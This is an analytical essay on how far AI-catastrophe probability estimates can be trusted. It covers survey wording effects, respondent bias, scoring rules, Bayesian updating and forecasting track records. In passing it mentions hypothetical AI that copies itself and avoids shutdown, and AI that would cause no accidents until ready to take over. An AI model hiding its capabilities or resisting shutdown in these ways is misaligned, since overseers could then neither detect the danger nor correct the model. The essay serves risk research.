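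There are other reasons to be cautious about AIRO's estimates. A benchmark can only score forecasts on questions that are answered soon, but AIRO's most important questions concern events that have never happened and may be decades away. The models also draw on the web, where LEAP's forecasts and many people's p(doom) are easy to find, so AIRO's estimates may partly repeat human opinion instead of providing a check on it. Two companies made all four models, so the models are more likely to share mistakes than four unrelated forecasters. The capabilities index ranks models by general ability, and a model that ranks high may still be poor at estimating the chance of rare disasters.

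With only four forecasts, the median is the average of the middle two, and replacing one forecast can change it a lot. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, Opus 5 gave the lowest figure, 1.5%, and GPT-6 Astra the highest, 7.5%. Since the median was 6%, the other two models must have given figures between 4.5% and 7.5%. If a new model that gave 1% replaced GPT-6 Astra, the median would fall to between 3% and 4%. Someone following the weekly figure might think the world had become safer when only the list of models had changed.

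### What the wording does

The 2023 survey of AI researchers included a test of question wording. Katja Grace, the survey's lead researcher, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that every respondent got one of three versions of a question, chosen at random. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

One version of the question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause this, with no time limit. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Adding "within the next 100 years" in a second version barely changed the answers, with a median of 5% again and a mean of 14.4%.

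Someone who expects AI to become either safe or fatal by 2060 has a good reason to ignore the time limit and give the same answer to both versions of the question. But at least a quarter of the answers in the same survey put the full automation of work after 2120, and people who expect the dangerous systems that late should have given a much lower figure for the next hundred years. The median also changes less than opinions do, because so many people choose 5%. Most likely, many respondents reported a general sense of how dangerous AI is, whatever the period. If so, dividing their answer by ten doesn't give their estimate for a decade, because they might also have said 5% if asked about ten years.

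The third version was about humans being unable to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10%. This is inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Different people answered the two versions, but they were assigned at random, so differences in opinion between the groups are unlikely to explain the gap. Mentioning loss of control probably reminded people of a specific way things could go wrong.

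Wording also affects forecasts of when AGI will arrive, on which any ten-year estimate depends. The survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The median date for occupations was 69 years later, though the two dates should have been close, since an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. A hundred-year limit hardly changed the estimates, which makes sense given the earlier date but not the later one.

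In the published version of the survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question. A journalist could accurately describe this group as a majority or a minority by choosing which question to cite.

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team found "a very different story" from the headlines about existential risk. The two surveys are still compatible, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance might name misinformation as the biggest worry, since it is already happening.

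Survey questions about policy don't measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People could favour that whether they think the risk is 1% or 50%.

### Telling 0.01% from 1%

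Wording has by far its largest effect on estimates of very small probabilities. The tournament's organisers asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% when they asked for a percentage. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" and gave examples such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

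We can't tell whether the format or the examples caused this, because the organisers changed both together. The lower figure is not necessarily closer to what people believe, since the examples of very rare events may have lowered their answers. But most people have little intuition for such small probabilities. A 0.01% chance of a catastrophe that kills 800 million people means 80,000 deaths on average, while a 1% chance means eight million.

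Grace doubts that this problem affects the survey of researchers much. She argues that someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% would type 0% or 1%, and that the many answers of 10% or 50% can hardly be misstatements of a tiny number. Her second argument is stronger, because the first implies that the public couldn't reach 5% by accident either, and the experiment suggests that they might have. AI researchers presumably handle numbers better than the average person, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on them.

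### Who takes part

AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 15% answered. If half of those who answered put the chance of catastrophe at 5% or more, they make up 7.5% of everyone contacted. The 85% who didn't answer could in principle all put it below 5%. So the survey's value depends on whether the people who answered hold similar views to those who didn't.

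AI Impacts described its survey's topic only as the future of AI progress, so that the invitation would not especially attract researchers worried about AI. Of those who started the survey, 95% reached the final page. The best evidence against such a bias is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median estimate as respondents overall, 5%. Grace found some response bias in both directions. Women were a third less likely than average to respond, and expected less extreme outcomes. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher risks.

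Other groups differ far more from researchers at large. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey and describes its typical respondent as a junior AI professional. Three-quarters of the respondents gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, compared with 38–51% of the conference authors who gave 10% or more. In the safety leaders' survey of February 2026, the median was 25%, five times the conference authors' median for nearly the same outcome and period.

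Neither group is necessarily biased, since people who study a danger may worry more because they know more. But a high estimate from a safety conference, like an early date for AGI, is partly a result of who attends. The tournament had a milder version of this problem. 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that pays unusual attention to AI risk.

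It isn't obvious who the right experts are. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, but a takeover would also involve governments, armies and power grids. Superforecasters may be better at judging how those would respond, but they may know less about what AI will be able to do. LEAP's mixture of specialists is a sensible compromise, although a panel can still underestimate a danger that only a few of its members understand.

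The researchers' answers are also getting old. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but it still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025 and listed no newer results on its blog in January 2026.

### Mean or median

The organisers have to combine the forecasters' answers. Suppose five forecasters give 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The median is 1% and the mean is 9.2%. If the highest estimate rises from 40% to 90%, the mean rises to 19.2% and the median stays at 1%. If instead the middle estimate rises from 1% to 3%, the median triples but the mean only rises to 9.6%.

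The mean suits a reader who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be right. The median is better if the extreme answers are probably mistakes. In surveys, some people enter 50% to mean they have no idea. If a tenth of respondents did so, their answers alone would add five percentage points to the mean. That could account for a good part of the gap between the researchers' median of 5% and their mean of 16.2%, but they may actually believe 50%. Organisers should publish the whole distribution so that readers can decide.

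Neither average is very informative when the organisers have recruited equal numbers from two opposing camps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarises a 2023 project that did this with concerned participants and sceptics. The median of the whole group would fall between the least worried concerned participant and the most worried sceptic, and might represent nobody's view.

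### Paying for forecasts of extinction

AI Impacts paid respondents $50 whatever they answered. Paying for accuracy, or letting people bet, would do more to encourage careful thought. But suppose a worried forecaster bets a sceptic $1,000 at even odds that AI will cause human extinction by September 2036. She loses $1,000 if she is wrong, and she cannot collect if she is right, because both of them will be dead. She should therefore refuse the bet even if she is nearly certain of extinction. A prediction market on extinction would have the same defect, so its price could be close to zero however worried the traders were.

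She does better if she gets the money first. The sceptic could give her $1,000 now, and she would repay it with something extra in 2036 if everyone is still alive. At 4% interest, an ordinary ten-year loan of $1,000 grows to $1,480. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she'll never have to repay, she should accept a repayment of up to

$1,480 ÷ 0.90 ≈ $1,644.

With a 1% chance of extinction, the figure is $1,495, and with 0.01% it is $1,480. Raising the interest rate from 4% to 4.1% would also add about $15. So these loans can reveal a large disagreement, but they can't distinguish a risk of 1% from one of 0.01%. The sceptic also has to trust her to repay the loan in ten years, after she has spent the money as if the world might end.

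Bets on a global catastrophe are slightly more practical than bets on human extinction, because most people could survive to collect. But a catastrophe that killed 800 million people might also disrupt the banks needed to pay the winners. For forecasts about 2100, most of today's forecasters won't live to see the result.

Even a prize that the winner could collect would do little to encourage accurate estimates of very small probabilities. Under the squared-error rule, someone who believes 0.01% but reports 1% expects to lose only (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001 points, by misreporting. Someone who believes 60% but reports 50% expects to lose 0.01 points, a hundred times as much. A forecaster who wants to win the prize and has limited time would therefore do better to spend that time on the second question.

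For its long-range questions, the 2022 tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. If the others are well informed and trying to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers should be to look for the truth too. The organisers can also pay out as soon as all the forecasts are in.

Comparing forecasters with their peers also removes some of the luck from their scores, as described in *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance may have judged well even if the day stays dry, but a score based on that one day would penalise her. According to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, scores based on peers are almost as good at identifying skilled forecasters as scores based on what happened.

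That evidence has to come from questions whose answers are known, and crowds tend to do fairly well on those. On an unprecedented question the whole crowd could be wrong, and reciprocal scoring would then reward people for predicting each other's wrong answers. If everyone has read the same list of estimates and most of them are 5%, 5% is a good guess at what the others will say, whether or not it is a good estimate of the risk.

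The method also discourages people from using information that only they have. If an employee of an AI company sees an alarming unreleased model and raises her own estimate from 2% to 20%, she should still predict that the other forecasters, who haven't seen it, will say 2%. The organisers can ask for her own estimate separately, but nothing rewards her for getting it right.

In the tournament, the 20% of superforecasters who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave a median estimate of 0.088% for the chance of extinction by AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. This is some evidence for the lower figure, but only if people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at judging the chance of a disaster with no precedent. So far, researchers have linked that skill only to accuracy on short-range questions.

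## How far the estimates can be checked

Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research identified superforecasters, tests a forecast by tying it to a measurable outcome, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting works badly when the outcome is everyone's death. If people are still alive in September 2036, their survival will be only weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate, because a 10% chance of extinction means a 90% chance of survival.

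### What ten quiet years would show

Suppose a reader finds two views of AI equally credible. One gives a 10% chance of catastrophe in the next ten years and the other gives 0.5%. Ten years then pass without a catastrophe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, weights each view by the probability it gave to what happened. The reader's confidence in the 10% view becomes

0.5 × 0.90 ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.995) ≈ 0.475.

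After ten years without a catastrophe, the reader's confidence in the worried view has fallen only from 50% to 47.5%. If every later decade carried the same risks, it would take about 220 years without a catastrophe for that confidence to fall to 10%. Very high estimates are easier to test. If the worried view had put the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 90%, the same ten years would have cut the reader's confidence in it to 9%.

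By 2036 the reader will also know whether AGI has arrived. How much this helps in checking the estimates depends on why the two views differ. In the table, the totals for the two views are still 10% and 0.5%, and the risk without AGI is zero under both.

| Why the views differ | Confidence in the 10% view if AGI arrives and no catastrophe follows | Confidence in it if AGI doesn't arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
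| Both give AGI a 50% chance, but put the risk after it at 20% and 1% | 45% | 50% |
| Both put the risk after AGI at 20%, but give AGI a 50% and a 2.5% chance | 95% | 34% |

The arrival of AGI would largely settle a disagreement about timing, but it would hardly change a disagreement about how dangerous AGI is, even if the decade ended without a catastrophe.

Years without a catastrophe can also give a worse forecaster the better record. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a large catastrophe, such as a pandemic. One happens every 50 years on average, and until it does, a forecaster who always says 0% outscores one who correctly says 2%. Even if it comes in the fiftieth year, their total squared-error penalties are close, at 1 for the first forecaster and 0.98 for the second.

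### The case against using the numbers

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on figures like these, though they don't object to forecasting as research. They say a government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to them, and that a probability can help do so only if the forecaster supports it with similar past cases, a reliable theory or a record of good judgement.

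A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which the insurer can tolerate. It is harder to choose a reference class for political events, though Tetlock has defended treating a Greek exit from the euro as one of many failed negotiations or broken agreements. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with many deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

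A theory can make up for a lack of observed cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture. There is no comparable theory or data for an AI-caused catastrophe. That was still true two years after the essay, when Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, reviewed five research traditions, consulted 22 experts at a workshop and produced an agenda of open questions.

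That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely between people. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller. The written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone could produce, such as that an AI might cool the planet to make its computers run faster and kill everyone by accident.

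Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a good forecasting record can't show who is right about very small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that F is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the squared-error rule.

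The huge numbers come from comparing total scores, where ordinary events outweigh the rare ones. An evaluator could make the task easier by looking only at the events that G put at 1%. About 0.5% of these would happen, and some 3,000 of them would usually be enough to show that 1% was too high. But the evaluator would need to know the outcomes of all 3,000. The missing reference class is a more serious problem than the rarity, because someone who is good at estimating the chance of plane crashes or dam failures may still be bad at estimating the chance of an AI takeover.

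Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and among people who work on AI safety, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. The logarithmic scoring rule also infinitely penalizes anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to err on the high side. The essay sets aside possible reasons for underestimating the risk, on the grounds that people who want restrictions must prove their case. This is a defensible political position, but it doesn't help estimate the risk.

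### Deciding without a reliable number

Hinton describes such figures as wild guesses. He told the BBC that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate", but in the same interview he called 10% not unreasonable. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer and a prominent sceptic, also calls any guess a wild one, but Scribner quotes him as adding an estimate without a number, that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

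Narayanan and Kapoor also make some estimates themselves. They note that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They write that this is about a thousand times higher than they would be comfortable calling techno-optimistic, which implies a threshold of about 0.015%. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader of the essay asked how they could know that if forecasts are so unreliable, and whether good policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

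Any decision about a safeguard implies some view of the risk, whether or not anybody states it. Suppose a government values a life at $1 million and is considering two measures against a catastrophe that would kill 800 million people. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would cost $10 billion and cut the ten-year risk by a tenth. Halting the most advanced AI work would cost $10 trillion and halve the risk. The screening is worth its cost if the ten-year risk is above

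$10 billion ÷ (0.1 × 800 million × $1 million) = 0.0125%,

and the halt is worth its cost if the risk is above

$10 trillion ÷ (0.5 × 800 million × $1 million) = 2.5%.

A minister who rejects the screening because nobody can estimate the risk is acting as if the risk were below 0.0125%. People who put the risk at 0.5% and people who put it at 10% can both support the screening without settling who is right, but they can't agree on the halt. The essay's criticism is strongest when applied to the halt, because the government would be imposing an enormous cost based on a number nobody can check.

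Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates, but only if those policies help even when the risk from AI is negligible. DNA screening would probably qualify, since it also protects against viruses that people design without AI. The condition seems too strict, because it would exclude a cheap measure that worked only against AI takeover, even if nearly every forecaster's estimate were high enough to justify it.

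Harford is more concerned with the purpose of forecasts than with their accuracy. People make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to help anyone make a decision. Even an accurate forecast can leave out what matters. He describes a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't seriously consider whether laptops and game consoles would meet it instead of mainframes. Similarly, someone who knows only that the risk of catastrophe is 10% doesn't know whether to prepare for an epidemic or a takeover.

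### What can be scored sooner

Harford sees some promise in forecasts of smaller, observable losses, which might be informative about larger ones. LEAP's cybercrime question is an example. The median expert expected Americans to report $35 billion in losses to the FBI in 2028 if AI progress is slow, and $50 billion if it is rapid. Anyone will be able to compare those forecasts with the FBI's total long before a ten-year window ends.

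It is much harder to estimate the chance of a global catastrophe from the record of small disasters. Suppose AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people once every two years, on average. If events become three times rarer with each tenfold increase in deaths, the chance of one that kills at least 800 million is about 0.18% over ten years. If they become five times rarer, the chance is about 0.005%, roughly forty times lower. A few years of data on small accidents would not be enough to tell reliably which pattern holds.

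The number of small accidents might also be a poor guide to the risk of a large one. If smaller disasters frighten governments into acting, as some LEAP respondents expected, more small accidents could lower the risk of a large one. And AI that could take over might cause no accidents until it was ready to do so.

Policy forecasts can also be checked early, but the result depends on the question's exact wording. LEAP's question about government restrictions covers only the initial release of an AI system. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. A panelist who had expected the government to intervene within weeks would have received no credit for being right.

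Narayanan and Kapoor prefer forecasts of what AI will be able to do, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They warn that precise criteria can make such forecasts trivial. The Metaculus forecast was 96% on a question about whether machines will match human intelligence by 2040. They agreed with that figure, but only because the question's criteria were about exams in maths, physics and computer science.

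### The search for early indicators

The 2023 adversarial collaboration looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would bring worried and sceptical forecasters closer together. Its 22 participants finished with median estimates of 20% in the worried group and 0.12% in the sceptical group for an AI-caused existential catastrophe, narrowly defined, by 2100. One of the strongest questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to one of the best questions would, on average, narrow the gap of roughly twenty percentage points by only about one point.

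An invented example shows why the answer to even a good question does so little to narrow disagreement. A worried forecaster who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% gives "yes" a 50% chance, and would move to 22% after a yes and 18% after a no. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% gives "yes" a 10% chance, and would move to 0.75% or 0.05%. A yes would raise both estimates but widen the gap between them from 19.9 points to 21.3, while a no would narrow it to 18. If the chance of a yes is 30%, halfway between their forecasts, the expected gap is 18.9 points, about one point less than before.

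Rosenberg and colleagues add that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that would resolve their disagreement, because if such a question existed, they would probably already disagree less.

The two groups would also learn from different events. Sceptics would look for AI seeking power in the real world, or for new lethal technologies, while the worried participants would look more to progress in alignment research. Most questions about AI's abilities or its near-term effect on the economy would do little to change either group's mind. This is unsurprising, since both gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. They disagreed mainly about how dangerous it would be and how soon the danger would follow, and they would learn little about either from ten years without a serious incident.

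The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group's median chance of AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. The sceptics spread this risk fairly evenly over the period, so most of it falls too late for anyone alive today to check.

### How the 2022 tournament's forecasts turned out

Some of the 2022 tournament's shorter-range forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers 38 questions with known answers. Both groups had expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

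| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, since faster improvement in language models produced them all. Together they probably favour the experts' view of AI progress by a ratio closer to that of a single result than to the 65 or so to 1 that independent results would give. Even a ratio of three to one would raise someone's confidence in that view from 50% to 75%, a far larger change than a decade without a catastrophe would produce.

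The same forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than there was. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Superforecasters seem to have assumed that most things change slowly, which made them more accurate than experts on hydrogen and less accurate on AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

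Later forecasts also mostly underestimated AI progress. In the survey of 2025 benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, the median forecast was almost exactly right for FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, but 20 points too low for a cybersecurity test. Forecasts of 2026 FrontierMath scores were too low as well. In August 2025 Todd, a member of LEAP, forecast that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most panelists expected. AI had scored 94% by that September. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them in September 2026.

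If a forecaster is right about everything else, mistakes in this direction make their ten-year estimate too low, because AGI will probably arrive sooner than they expect. The biases Narayanan and Kapoor describe would make the estimates too high, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The errors in benchmark forecasts provide no evidence about what happens after AGI arrives.

### From short-range accuracy to catastrophe

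Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who wanted to use the tournament's risk figures should prefer the superforecasters' to the experts', because past research had found that trained forecasters do better than specialists. The tournament's own results, published in 2025, don't support that preference. The institute also found that the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on existential risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because 38 questions can't separate people of similar ability very well.

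Skilled forecasters also disagree. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record on short-range questions, and reports that its members expect AI to transform the world more than the tournament's superforecasters did. An organiser can therefore get a high or a low figure depending on which skilled forecasters take part.

A record of forecasting AI's abilities is also hard to extend to a forecast of catastrophe. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a detailed scenario for 2026 that Kokotajlo published in 2021. The scenario's technical forecasts mostly came true, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves before answering. It was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where it predicted a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. A forecast of catastrophe needs both technical and political judgement,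 because whether dangerous AI kills a tenth of humanity depends partly on how governments respond.

The case for trusting AI models is similar but more complicated. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, ForecastBench takes some of its questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest from prediction platforms. Neither kind is much like AIRO's questions about catastrophe.

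Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, so the models were compared with human performance at only one point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an obvious interest in the result, but the institute lists the same limitation.

AIRO relies on general-purpose models, not the systems that matched the best human forecasters. Those systems came from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, and the leading one, from Cassi, combined several models with its own process for searching and filtering the news. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems and expects them to match the best human forecasters by the end of 2026. AIRO's models had therefore probably not reached that level when they made their forecasts in September.

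AI forecasters also have known weaknesses on the kinds of questions that matter here. About a year before Alexander's article, the institute found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones. Like people, they have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

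The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on as often as they like, which nobody can do with the real world. The same method could test forecasts of rare disasters, because a thousand replays would show how often one happens. Success in Freeciv would be only modest evidence about forecasts of AI catastrophe, but the game would test forecasts of rare events, which ForecastBench largely does not.

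### What a ten-year figure can be used for

A ten-year figure is most useful for comparing AI with other dangers, provided the same people or models estimated both. For a catastrophe from any cause that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, AIRO gives 8.5% and the LEAP experts 4.2%. Their figures for AI alone are 6% and 2%, so AI accounts for 71% of the total risk according to AIRO and about 48% according to LEAP. The two estimates of the risk from AI differ by a factor of three, but the estimates of its share differ by a factor of only 1.5. Officials dividing a budget between dangers need to know AI's share of the risk more than its absolute size. Harford complains that talk of AI doom distracts people from nuclear war and pandemics, and estimating these dangers together partly addresses this. The shares will be wrong, though, if forecasters exaggerate only the most discussed danger.

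Estimates from the same source can also be compared over time. If AIRO's ten-year estimate doubled while its models and questions stayed the same, the cause would probably be news that pointed to more danger, even if both estimates were ten times too high. When a new model replaces an old one, the institute could run both for a few weeks to see how much of any change comes from the new model rather than from events. Human panels need a similar check because their membership changes too.

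These figures are not accurate enough for calculations that need the right order of magnitude. Whether a $10 trillion halt is worthwhile depends on whether the chance of catastrophe is closer to 0.5% or 10%, and we can't determine that from ForecastBench scores or from ten years without a catastrophe. Gowers's calculation that a reduction of 0.1 percentage points would save eight million lives is a reasonable way to explain what is at stake, but no existing method could detect a change that small.

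A government also can't tell from the total how much a particular policy would help. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compared AI with asteroids. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids if people do nothing, then estimate how much a deflection mission would change it. AI has no such baseline, because it exists only through human activity and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them useful. The government would have to ask for estimates of the risk with and without the policy, and specify what else companies would do in each case.
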